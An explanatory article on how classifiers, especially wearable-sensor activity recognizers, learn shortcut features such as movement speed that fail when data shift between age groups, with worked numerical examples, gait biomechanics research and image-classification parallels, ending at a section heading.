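# How spurious correlations and shortcut features make classifiers fail when data shift between domains

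## What it means for a classifier to rely on a shortcut

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a few seconds of motion-sensor readings, and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers usually create its rule by gathering examples with known labels and running a training procedure that searches for a rule matching those labels. The search can use any regularity that helps, including some that hold only in the population that supplied the examples. For example, fast movement is a good sign of running in recordings of young adults but a worse one in recordings of people in their eighties, whose run may be no faster than a student's brisk walk. A classifier that relies on speed can therefore do well on the first population and badly on the second. Machine-learning researchers call a rule a *shortcut* when it relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training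 data but predicts it differently, or not at all, somewhere else.

### From sensor signal to activity label

Human activity recognition (HAR) identifies what a person is doing from sensor signals. Most signals come from accelerometers, which measure acceleration along three axes, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation about three axes. Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition using Wearables*, describe the traditional pipeline in five steps: record the signals, clean them, cut the stream into short windows, compute features from each window, and pass the features to a classifier.

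The window usually slides along the recording by less than its own length, so neighboring windows share readings. Seregina, Lalanda and Vega (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR*, use a common setting of 50 readings per second and windows of 128 readings (2.56 seconds), with half of each window overlapping the next. Three accelerometer channels and three gyroscope channels make each window a grid of 128 × 6 = 768 numbers, which is the classifier's only input. A window may even cut a step in two, as *Signature-Based Feature Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) points out. The label comes from someone's annotation of the recording, and if the activity changes partway through a window, the window can take the majority label. *Real-Time Human Activity Recognition on Edge Microcontrollers* (2026) follows that convention, with 20 healthy volunteers whose mean age was 22.

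In older systems, an engineer picks statistics as features, such as the mean and variance of each channel, the correlation between axes and the energy of the signal. Neural networks learn their own features from the raw window. Both kinds of features can easily reflect speed, since variance and energy rise when a person moves more vigorously. An engineer can see "energy" in a list of hand-picked features, but a network's learned features come with no such list.

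### What training minimizes, and what a test can detect

Training needs a measure of error. A loss function ℓ gives a number for each example, small when the classifier's output f(x) agrees with the true label y and large when it does not. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

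Nobody can compute the expected loss over everything the same source could produce, so this average serves as an estimate. The average depends on a rule's answers but not on how the rule reaches them. If speed reproduces the labels as well as the full pattern of the stride does, the two rules have equal empirical risk, and other properties of training, such as which cue is easier to learn, determine which rule the classifier learns.

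Developers then test the classifier on examples they kept out of training, typically a random part of the same collection. Such a test set is called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy problem to show that an i.i.d. test can miss a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on an i.i.d. test set, because its shapes appear in the same places. The network had learned location, but this became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes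 and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

Accuracy on an i.i.d. test set estimates how often a rule matches the label on data from the training source. Two rules that match the label equally often on this data have the same expected accuracy, even if they behave differently on data from other sources. A larger test set from the same source estimates that accuracy more precisely but still doesn't distinguish the rules.

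### Domains and the ways they differ

A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one person, one age group, one hospital or one model of phone. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, define it formally as a set of possible inputs, a set of labels, and a joint distribution P(x, y) over the two. They count a new user, device or sensor position as a new domain, but not a change of units, which leaves the process that generated the data the same. The *source domain* is the one a model trains on, and the *target domain* is the one where people later use it. *Domain generalization* means training a model on several source domains in the hope that it will do well on a target domain it never trained on.

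*Distribution shift* is any difference between the joint distribution P(x, y) in training and in use. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) covers three special cases, each of which changes one part of P(x, y) and leaves another unchanged.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, does not. Seregina and colleagues give the example of older adults walking more slowly than younger ones. In label shift, the mix of activities changes but each activity looks the same. The mix can differ a great deal. *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (Khayami, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes everyday smartwatch recordings of older adults in which sitting and standing fill 87% of the windows and running fills fewer than 2%. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes,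 so the same movement gets a different label. For example, one study might label shuffling about a kitchen as walking and another might label it as standing.

In the covariate-shift example, the same difference between two populations can be covariate shift for the complete signal and concept shift for one feature of it. An old person's slow run may still be recognizable as a run from the whole window x, in which case P(y | x) is unchanged. But among windows at some middling speed, the proportion that are running is higher for older people than for students, so P(y | speed) changes. A classifier that in effect reduces the window to speed therefore faces concept shift, even though the complete signal contained enough information to avoid it.

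In practice, the shifts also occur together. Khayami and colleagues note that when a model built on scripted recordings of younger adults is applied to older adults' daily lives, the population, the environment and the way of labeling all change at once. Researchers also use the names inconsistently. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) leaves every running window out of training, tests on running, and calls the result label shift. By Napoli and Borin's definition, this is a different task, because the classifier has no label for running.

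### Core features and spurious features

Suppose the input divides into two parts, x = (c, s). Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, call c the *core* feature and s the *spurious* feature when

P_train(c | y) = P_use(c | y)

P_train(s | y) ≠ P_use(s | y)

For running, c might be the moment in each stride when both feet are off the ground, provided that this identifies running at every age considered. Speed is s, because in the windows labeled "running", older people move more slowly than younger people.

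Besides satisfying the inequality, a spurious feature must predict the label in training. A sensor's temperature may differ between two laboratories, but if it has nothing to do with the activity, it can't serve as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) includes a similar condition in its definition, requiring that, given c, the feature s still carries information about the label in training but none in use. This is narrower than necessary. Speed, for example, usually still helps predict the activity among older adults. And if c fully determines the label, s can add no information, so the definition would exclude cases that researchers call spurious, such as the background in a photograph of a clearly recognizable bird. A looser definition suits activity recognition better: a spurious feature predicts the label in training,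 and its relation to the label changes in other domains.

Under any of these definitions, a feature is spurious relative to a set of domains. If the domains are students at five universities, speed may relate to running in the same way in all of them, which makes it a core feature. Adding a retirement home makes speed spurious, even though the students' data hasn't changed. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found that 44% explained spuriousness as a failure to generalize, but authors rarely specified which distributions a correlation should generalize to. No rule holds under every possible distribution, so requiring correlations to generalize without specifying the domains would make every correlation spurious.

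Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to describe a correlation that is not causal. Only 12 of the 287 papers used it that way. Bell and Wang give an example in which the two senses differ. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the relation is stable, so a model could use one to predict the other quite well. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that the background of a bird photograph is spurious for classifying the bird by its body but relevant for classifying it by habitat.

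Data from a single domain therefore cannot reveal which of its features are spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a training method that looks for correlations that stay stable across several training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that this method depends on the spurious correlations varying among those environments. Data from five universities full of students would not help the method determine whether speed is a spurious feature.

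A spurious feature in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it, which not every model trained on that data will do. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in sound recordings and found four cases of shortcut learning, as well as models that did not rely on the planted cue.

### Three faults that resemble a shortcut

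A chance correlation is an accident of a small sample. If three of the four people who ran in a study happened to wear the watch loosely, looseness will predict running in that study. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlations, so the boundary between chance and spurious correlations is partly a matter of vocabulary. The remedies still differ, because more data from the same source will remove a chance correlation, while more recordings of young adults will only strengthen the evidence that speed means running.

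A classifier overfits to noise when it fits quirks of individual training examples. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitted rules, which fail an i.i.d. test, from shortcuts, which pass it.

With a leaked label, the input contains the answer itself, for example in a field of the data file that records which scripted activity the participant was told to perform. An i.i.d. test will not expose this fault either. But the field records the experimenters' instructions rather than the person's movement, and it will be absent when the classifier is used. Speed, by contrast, can still be measured in every domain, so a classifier that relies on it keeps giving confident answers.

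### How the term came into use

Researchers described the problem before it was called shortcut learning. In 2011 the computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that a classifier could tell, far more often than chance, which of a dozen well-known image collections a picture came from. Each collection had its own biases, and a model could learn them. Other researchers wrote of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues brought this work together under the name *shortcut learning*, using "shortcuts" for rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The term has since spread beyond image classification. Tanaka and colleagues apply it to software that picks optimization algorithms, and *When Listening Becomes Easier*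 (2026) applies it to robots that respond to an irrelevant object in view instead of the instruction they received. According to Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, the term still has no agreed formal definition: some authors use "shortcut" for a feature that fails under distribution shift, some for one whose link to the label is not causal, and some for one that small adversarial changes to the input can break. The first sense is the one that matters when a classifier moves between domains.

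### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut because the examples that would expose it are rare. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and look at the group where the model does worst. Take an invented set of 1,000 windows and a classifier whose whole rule is "fast means running":

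| | Slow movement | Fast movement |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 475 windows, 100% correct | 25 windows, 0% correct |
| Running | 25 windows, 0% correct | 475 windows, 100% correct |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in the table, is 0%. The 50 windows in which speed predicts the wrong label form the *minority group*. In a target domain where all four cells were equally common, the same classifier would score 50%.

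Real networks seldom rely on a shortcut alone. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest for any combination of bird type and background, was 60.0%.

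Low accuracy in one group suggests that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but does not prove it. The classifier may do badly on a rare group simply because it had few examples to learn from, as with the 56 images here. Measuring accuracy by group also requires someone to have guessed the cue and labeled it. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that without such labels, it is hard to tell a robust model from one that is "right for the wrong reasons".

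### A fall in accuracy and its cause

A classifier can perform worse in a new domain for reasons other than a shortcut. Napoli and Borin cite earlier studies of human activity recognition (HAR) in which performance dropped by up to about 40% on unseen users or datasets. A shortcut could cause such a drop, but so could noisier signals, a different mix of activities or a different annotator. To show that a shortcut is responsible, an experimenter has to change the suspected cue while keeping the correct label the same.

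A model by Tanaka and colleagues predicts which of two optimization algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem, using statistics of the problem's numerical values. Both algorithms use only the rank order of those values, so stretching the values without reordering them changes many of the statistics but not which algorithm wins. The model's R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it accounts for, fell from 0.85 on the original test problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A second model, restricted to statistics that stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 on both. Because the correct answers were identical, only reliance on irrelevant information could explain the first model's drop. Testing on the original problems alone had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

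No operation in activity recognition is this clean, because an older person's recording differs from a student's in speed, stride, posture and often labeling. Differences in speed alone can make the same activity look different from person to person (intra-class interference) and make one person's run look like another's walk (inter-class interference).

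## How speed and stride length can mislead an activity classifier

Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *We Need a More Robust Classifier*, use running to explain intra-class and inter-class interference. In their setting, a model trains on one group of people after another, without keeping the earlier groups' recordings, and must still work for all of them. If the model first learns running from older adults, whose steps are short and slow, it may treat short strides and a low step frequency as the general mark of running. When it then trains on younger adults, who run with long, quick strides, it may treat those as the mark of running instead. This is intra-class interference. Inter-class interference arises because an older adult's run, with its low step frequency and acceleration, can resemble a younger adult's walk. After training on the younger group, the model may associate these features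 with walking and mislabel the older group's runs.

Both problems can occur without sequential training. A classifier trained only on students, for example, can have both at once when it is used at a retirement home.

Liu and colleagues use the running example as an illustration and do not test it. They propose a training method, DualCD, and evaluate it on two activity datasets and two sets of brain-activity recordings. The first activity dataset has 10,299 windows, the same number as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), which was collected from 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48. The activities are walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, sitting, standing and lying down. It includes no running and no older adults. The second activity dataset has nine users, each treated as a separate domain, and no experiment in the paper groups people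 by age. The results therefore can't show whether slow running by older adults ever caused an error.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the two mechanisms easier to follow. Let speeds within each activity follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters per second (m/s), and let walking and running be equally common:

| | Average walking speed | Average running speed | Best threshold |
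|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 1.4 m/s | 3.2 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
| Older people | 1.0 m/s | 2.1 m/s | 1.55 m/s |

A classifier that uses only speed should label everything above some threshold as running. If the two activities are equally common and their speeds have equal spread, the best threshold is halfway between their average speeds.

For the young, that threshold is 2.3 m/s, three standard deviations from either average, and the rule labels 99.9% of their windows correctly. The rule also labels older people's walking correctly, but it mislabels about 75% of their running as walking. Their average running speed is 0.2 m/s below the threshold, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, and about 75% of a bell curve lies below a point that far above its average.

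A threshold of 1.55 m/s, learned from the older group, correctly classifies about 97% of that group's own windows, but it labels about 31% of young people's walking as running. A classifier trained on young people makes the opposite error and misses runs.

The example also shows how the two mechanisms depend on each other. Older people run 1.1 m/s slower than young people on average, which is the intra-class difference. This difference causes errors because it moves older runs toward the walking class. At 2.1 m/s, an average older run is 0.7 m/s faster than the average young walk and 1.1 m/s slower than the average young run. If older people instead ran 1.1 m/s faster than the young, the intra-class difference would be equally large, but the young group's threshold would still classify practically all older runs correctly.

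Training on both groups helps but doesn't remove all the errors. With equal numbers of young and older people, the best single threshold is about 1.76 m/s, which mislabels about 12% of young people's walks and 13% of older people's runs. These errors remain even though the training data cover running at both ages, because some young people walk as fast as some older people run. Speed alone can't separate those walks from those runs, so the classifier would need another feature or information about who is wearing the sensor.

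### Adding a better cue

Suppose the classifier also has a flight detector, which indicates whether both feet are off the ground at the same time during a stride. The detector is right 95% of the time for both activities and both age groups, and within each activity, its mistakes are unrelated to speed.

The best way to combine two such cues is to add their log-odds. The log-odds of running, L, is the natural logarithm of the probability of running divided by the probability of walking. It is positive when running is more likely and zero when the two are equally likely. Among the young, a speed v contributes

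L_speed = [(3.2 − 1.4) / 0.3²] · (v − 2.3) = 20 · (v − 2.3)

and the detector contributes

L_flight = ± ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ± 2.94

with a plus sign if it reports flight and a minus sign if it doesn't. The best rule for the young says "running" whenever the sum is above zero.

Suppose an older person runs at an ordinary speed of 2.1 m/s, and the detector correctly registers flight. Speed contributes 20 × (2.1 − 2.3) = −4 and flight contributes +2.94, so speed outweighs flight and the total is −1.06. That corresponds to a 26% probability of running, so the rule wrongly classifies the run as walking.

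A detector reading is worth only as much as 2.94 / 20 = 0.15 m/s of speed. It moves the threshold from 2.3 down to 2.15 m/s when there is flight, and up to 2.45 m/s when there isn't. Of the older group's runs, 43% exceed the lower threshold and 12% exceed the higher one. The share that the rule gets right is therefore

0.95 × 0.43 + 0.05 × 0.12 ≈ 0.41

The three possible rules compare as follows:

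| Rule | Young people's windows correct | Older people's runs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | 99.87% | 25% |
| Flight detector alone | 95% | 95% |
| Both, combined in the best way for the young | 99.95% | 41% |

A developer testing on young people would choose the combined rule and rank the detector last, but the detector is by far the best of the three for older people's running.

This result can occur without any flaw in training. The combined rule is the best possible rule for young people given these two inputs, so a perfect training procedure with unlimited data from young people would find it. The rule also uses the core feature. A shortcut can therefore do most of its damage even in a classifier that has also learned the right cue, if the spurious cue carries more weight.

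### Speed is not irrelevant to the class

It would be easy to conclude that speed is "class-irrelevant", a property of the person that has nothing to do with the activity. The same arithmetic shows otherwise. Among older people, a speed v contributes

L_speed = [(2.1 − 1.0) / 0.3²] · (v − 1.55) = 12.2 · (v − 1.55)

At 2.1 m/s this comes to +6.7, or odds of about 830 to 1 in favor of running. Among the young, the same speed gives −4, or odds of about 55 to 1 against running, so it is strong evidence in both populations but for opposite conclusions.

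Discarding speed therefore lowers accuracy. The best rule combining both cues for older people classifies 98.8% of their windows correctly, compared with 95% for the flight detector alone. Anyone who knows the wearer's age group, or can collect a few labeled windows from the wearer, could keep speed and adjust its threshold. Ignoring speed makes more sense when the classifier has to work for a stranger and nothing in its input indicates how speed relates to activity for that person.

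Liu and colleagues advise only that step frequency and stride length "should not be used as decisive class criteria". The causal theory behind their method makes the stronger assumption that the other features have no effect on the label once the causal feature is given. That assumption fails for a detector that is wrong 5% of the time, because speed can then help catch the detector's errors.

They propose "periodically accelerating movements" as the causal feature of running. But a walker's body also speeds up and slows down with every step, so something more specific must distinguish running from walking.

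### What makes a gait a run

According to *The development of mature gait patterns in children during walking and running*, the most common way to tell the two gaits apart is to check for a flight phase, when both feet are in the air. The example's detector looks for this phase. The order of footfalls doesn't help because the feet land alternately, half a stride apart, in both gaits, as *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* points out. Researchers instead use the *duty factor*, the fraction of the stride that one foot spends on the ground. A duty factor below 0.5 means running, because if each foot is down for less than half the stride, both must be in the air at some point.

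Some people run without having both feet off the ground at once, a gait called grounded running. Davis, Fox and colleagues review research on it in *Mechanics, energetics and implementation of grounded running technique*. They report that 16% of participants in a large marathon and 33% of those in a 5 km recreational run moved this way, at speeds between 1.52 and 2.88 m/s. Older adults may adopt it more readily because they run more slowly and bounce less. People tend to switch from walking to running at about 2 m/s, so the flight phase is least dependable near the speeds where walking and running are hardest to distinguish.

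This matters for the worked example, in which the average older run is at 2.1 m/s. Suppose a third of the older group's runs were grounded, the same proportion as in the 5 km event. The detector would still be right about *flight* 95% of the time, but it would report flight in only 65% of older people's runs. If it were used alone to classify those runs, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 65%, and the combined rule's accuracy would fall from 41% to 32%. Flight, which served as the core feature, would then relate differently to the label in the two groups, just as speed did. The example's assumption that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to speed would also fail, because runs without a flight phase would be concentrated among the slow ones.

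A definition based on mechanics works better for grounded running. In walking, the body moves over the supporting leg like an upside-down pendulum and is highest in the middle of the step. In running, the leg compresses like a spring and the body is lowest at that point. *Duty Factor Is a Viable Measure to Classify Spontaneous Running Forms* notes that grounded running has this springlike motion but no flight phase. Davis and colleagues add that in grounded running, the vertical force of the foot on the ground peaks only once per step, and both feet are on the ground together for less time than in walking.

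Another mechanical test compares changes in gravitational potential energy and kinetic energy. In a pendulum, one falls as the other rises, while in a bouncing gait they rise and fall together. Researchers measure the percentage of time the two change in the same direction, called congruity, and count a gait as running if it is above 50%. The guinea fowl in *A velocity-loop view of avian gait* had a congruity of about 30% when walking, 78% in grounded runs and 81% in runs with flight. Their grounded runs had a duty factor of about 0.57, so the footfall definition would have classified them as walking.

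The springlike motion looks like a more stable cue than flight across adults of different ages, but its stability isn't settled. *The development of mature gait patterns in children* limits the spring description to running "at least in adults", so a set of domains that included small children might need a different cue. A watch also measures the movement of a wrist, which reflects the height of the body's center of mass only indirectly, so the cue could be hard to recover from the signal even if it is stable in the body.

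Running styles also vary gradually. *Mind to Move* (Gindre, Lussiana and colleagues, 2026) describes the named styles as regions along a spectrum, with contact time, stride and bounce varying continuously across people and speeds. Class labels divide that spectrum, and different studies may draw the boundaries in different places.

Some studies use speed to separate running from walking. *Agreement Between the OptoGait and Instrumented Treadmill System*, which compares two instruments for measuring gait, defined running by a minimum speed of 2.7 m/s to exclude walking. This was reasonable for its participants, 30 healthy recreational runners with a mean age of about 31. But if someone labeled an activity dataset by the same criterion, speed would be part of the definition of running, and a classifier that relied on speed would only be reproducing that definition. In the invented older group,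 only about 2% of runs would meet the criterion.

### What changes with age

Speed equals stride length multiplied by stride frequency, so a slower runner takes shorter strides, fewer strides per second, or both. In the illustration by Liu and colleagues, stride length and frequency both fall with age. Measurements of real runners support the decline in stride length but not in frequency.

In *Older Runners Retain Youthful Running Economy despite Biomechanical Differences*, Beck, Kipp and colleagues (2016) had 15 young runners (mean age 21) and 15 older runners (mean age 69) run on a treadmill at the same three speeds. At 2.46 m/s, the young runners took 1.37 strides per second of 1.80 m each, while the older runners took 1.45 strides per second of 1.70 m each. Across the three speeds, the older group's stride frequency was 4% to 6% higher. Some of the difference came from body size rather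 than age, since the older runners' legs were about 5% shorter and stride length relative to leg length was similar in the two groups. In *Differences in Physical Characteristics of the Lower Extremity and Running Biomechanics*, Kim and Park (2022) found the same pattern in 75 men from their 20s to their 80s running at 3.1 m/s. Stride length fell with age (a correlation of −0.54), and stride frequency tended to rise.

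On a treadmill at a fixed speed, people who take shorter strides must take more of them. People wearing a fitness tracker choose their own pace, so studies that let speed vary are closer to how trackers are used. The 110 runners in *The relationships between age and running biomechanics* (2016), aged 18 to 60, ran at their usual training pace. The older runners were slower because they took shorter strides, while their stride rate showed no such decline. In *Spatiotemporal and kinematic adjustments in master runners*, Jamkrajang, Suwanmana and colleagues (2023) instead matched runners by effort, setting each person's speed to use 70% of their maximum oxygen uptake. The younger group (mean age 24) took steps 16% longer than the older group (mean age 47), at a similar step frequency.

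None of these four studies found the low step frequency that the illustration attributes to older runners. This matters for a sensor-based classifier because step frequency appears directly in an accelerometer signal as its rhythm, while stride length can affect the signal only through the size and shape of the movements. At Beck and colleagues' middle speed, a 2.56-second window would contain about 3.5 strides from a young runner and 3.7 from an older one. A model that relied on rhythm might therefore transfer fairly well between ages, while one that relied on the strength of the movement might not.

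"Low acceleration" is also only partly right. Beck and colleagues found that, at matched speeds, the main peak in vertical force on the ground was 8% to 11% lower in older runners, but the sharp peak at landing was 13% to 18% higher. Kim and Park found no significant relation between age and either impact or peak force. Whether an older person's run produces a weaker signal may depend on which part of the stride the feature reflects and where the person wears the sensor.

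The size of the drop in speed is another weak point of the worked example. According to Newswise's *Let's Continue Running as We Age*, which summarizes the study of runners aged 18 to 60, stride length and speed fell by about 15% between the ages of 20 and 60. A drop of that size would reduce the example's average running speed from 3.2 to 2.7 m/s, and the threshold of 2.3 m/s would mislabel only about 8% of runs. The example's figure of 75% depends on a drop of about a third. The correlation between age and speed in that study was also weak, at −0.27, so age accounted for about 7% of the variation in speed. Jamkrajang and colleagues' young runners averaged 2.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.67 m/s, more than twice the spread in the example, and some of them ran more slowly than the example's average older person.

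These studies probably understate the difference in the general population, because they recruited people who run regularly. Beck and colleagues' participants ran at least three times a week. Even so, only ten of the 15 older runners could complete the fastest trial, at 2.91 m/s, without exceeding the study's limit on exertion, while all 15 young runners could. A 70-year-old who rarely runs may differ much more from a student, but these studies included no such people.

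The evidence on flight is also mixed. Beck and colleagues found duty factors 7% to 8% larger in older runners, which brings them closer to walking. But at the slowest speed, 2.01 m/s, their average contact time and stride frequency give a duty factor of about 0.41, still low enough for a clear flight phase. In *Predicting Temporal Gait Kinematics*, duty factor depended on speed and running style but not on age or sex. *Reference biomechanical parameters and natural asymmetry among runners across the age spectrum* also found no consistent change in stride timing or length with age. Flight may therefore be a good cue for trained runners of any age but a poorer one for the slow, occasional runners whom an activity classifier is most likely to misclassify.

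### Running in men and women

In *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about domains divided by sex rather than age, and they show some data from USC-HAD, a public dataset with 14 subjects. A figure compares the accelerometer signals of one man and one woman while running, along with each sex's average for the summed size of the changes in acceleration on all three axes. The men's signals have a larger amplitude. Xiong and colleagues argue that a model could learn to associate running with the faster pace of some men, and then make mistakes when the pace is slower, for example among women.

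The figure supports the first part of the intra-class account, that the same activity looks different in two groups. It doesn't compare women's running with men's walking, which would be needed to show inter-class interference. A difference in amplitude also doesn't establish that any classifier relied on amplitude. That would take a test that altered only the amplitude.

It is also unclear whether sex explains the difference. The 14 subjects ranged from 160 to 185 cm in height and from 43 to 80 kg in weight, and with so few people, body size and individual style could easily produce a gap between two averages. *Interactions of sex and aging on spatiotemporal metrics in non-pathological gait*, a meta-analysis, suggests that differences in gait speed between men and women may result from size rather than sex. If so, a tall woman's signals might resemble those of the men in the dataset, and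 collecting equal numbers of men and women would not guarantee a good range of amplitudes.

Xiong and colleagues treat the signal as a mixture of causal factors, which indicate the activity, and non-causal factors such as the subject's sex, which are independent of it. Sex can be independent of the activity if men and women in the dataset run equally often. But the classifier receives amplitude rather than sex as an input, and amplitude depends on both the person and the activity, since almost anyone's amplitude rises when they start running. Removing everything in the signal that differs between men and women would therefore also remove some of the evidence for running.

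### The same distinction in photographs

Image researchers distinguish two kinds of error that correspond only partly to the two kinds of interference. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found 322 spurious cues across 233 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They call a cue harmful if it alone can trigger a class label when the object is absent.

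In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier applies a label to images that contain the cue but not the object. A feeder was visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and classifiers labeled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds "hummingbird". With a *spurious shared feature*, two classes share a cue that is more common in the training images of one of them. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, and a classifier that has seen them more often with fireboats may call a fountain a fireboat. The same cue can cause both errors, since classifiers also labeled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

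Inter-class interference is close to the shared-feature case. Slow movement occurs in both walking and running, but among the young it nearly always means walking, so the classifier labels an older person's slow run "walking". In the photographs, a shared feature can cause errors within a single domain, because some fountains in the original collection also have water jets. But slow running is so rare among the invented young people that the activity classifier's error becomes common only when the population changes.

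Intra-class interference has no direct counterpart in this scheme, which describes what happens when a misleading cue is present. An older person's run is hard to recognize because the expected cue, speed, is missing. A closer comparison is a case Neuhaus and colleagues cite from earlier work, in which a classifier failed to recognize a cow on a beach because there was no grass. With only two labels, a missing cue and a shared cue produce the same error, because the classifier labels any run it doesn't recognize as walking. A longer list of activities would separate the two, because an unrecognized run could also be labeled as stair climbing.

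In activity recognition, a class extension would occur when a classifier assigns a movement outside its listed activities to one of them because the movement has the cue. For example, it might report running when someone shakes a watch hard enough. This is harder to study than the feeder example because Neuhaus and colleagues could look for photographs with a feeder and no hummingbird, but speed can't be present without a movement, and every movement has some speed.

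The photographs do allow a direct measurement of how much models differ in their reliance on the same cue. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested four classifiers on the 75 images that Neuhaus and colleagues had collected for the hummingbird class, none of which shows a hummingbird. The classifiers labeled 93%, 60%, 37% and 33% of the images as hummingbirds.

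## Theory: why training favours the easier cue

A classifier may use a spurious feature because it adds information about the label in the source domain, as in the walking and running example. But classifiers also use spurious features that add no information. In Waterbirds, the bird's body always determines the label, yet networks still rely on the background. To explain such cases, theorists study the training procedure, during which a network can learn an easy feature early and then learn little from a harder one.

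### Two explanations and their predictions

The *Bayes-optimal* classifier for a distribution is the rule with the lowest expected error on it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that common explanations of shortcut learning assume this classifier uses the shortcut. If it does, more data from the same source or longer training only brings a model closer to a rule that relies on the spurious feature. This informational explanation does not apply when the core feature determines the label, because the Bayes-optimal classifier then needs no other feature. Puli and colleagues call such problems, for example judging hair color from a photograph, perception tasks.

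The other explanation concerns the dynamics of training. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each of the network's weights (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data, and the path SGD takes determines which one the network reaches.

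| | The spurious feature adds information | Training favors the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| More data from the same source | Reliance remains | Reliance may fall |
| Longer training | Reliance remains | Reliance may fall, often very slowly |
| A core feature that always gives the right label | Reliance disappears | Reliance can remain |

The entries in the last column are vague because theories of training dynamics disagree about what more data and longer training would do.

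### Simplicity bias

Researchers had long suspected that SGD finds simple rules first, which would help explain why large networks do well on new data from the same source. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined "simple" and showed that the same tendency can do harm. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class has positive values and the other negative values, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range.

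Shah and colleagues studied data with one single-cut feature, one three-band feature and many noise features, where either of the first two predicts the label perfectly. They proved that a network with one hidden layer soon places nearly all its weight on the single-cut feature, while its weights on the three-band feature hardly move from their random starting values. A simple calculation suggests that these weights barely change because the three-band feature has the same average value for both classes, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. While the weights are still small, the updates from the two sides nearly cancel.

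An experiment with a less reliable simple feature separates the two explanations well. The single-cut feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while several seven-band features predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy. When the simple feature was also present, they relied on it exclusively and reached only about 95% on test data. Under the informational explanation, they should have relied on the banded features, which carried more information.

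Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Each image in one class contained a zero and a car, and each image in the other contained a one and a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect on their output. Yet one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes part of this result. It treats the top-ranked components of a trained network as its most important features and finds that networks generally respond to the photograph. The two findings may be compatible, because a network can contain a feature that has little effect on its output.

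Another difficulty is that the definition depends on constructed data, whose features someone has chosen in advance. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observed that the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature, and they supplied one only for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation

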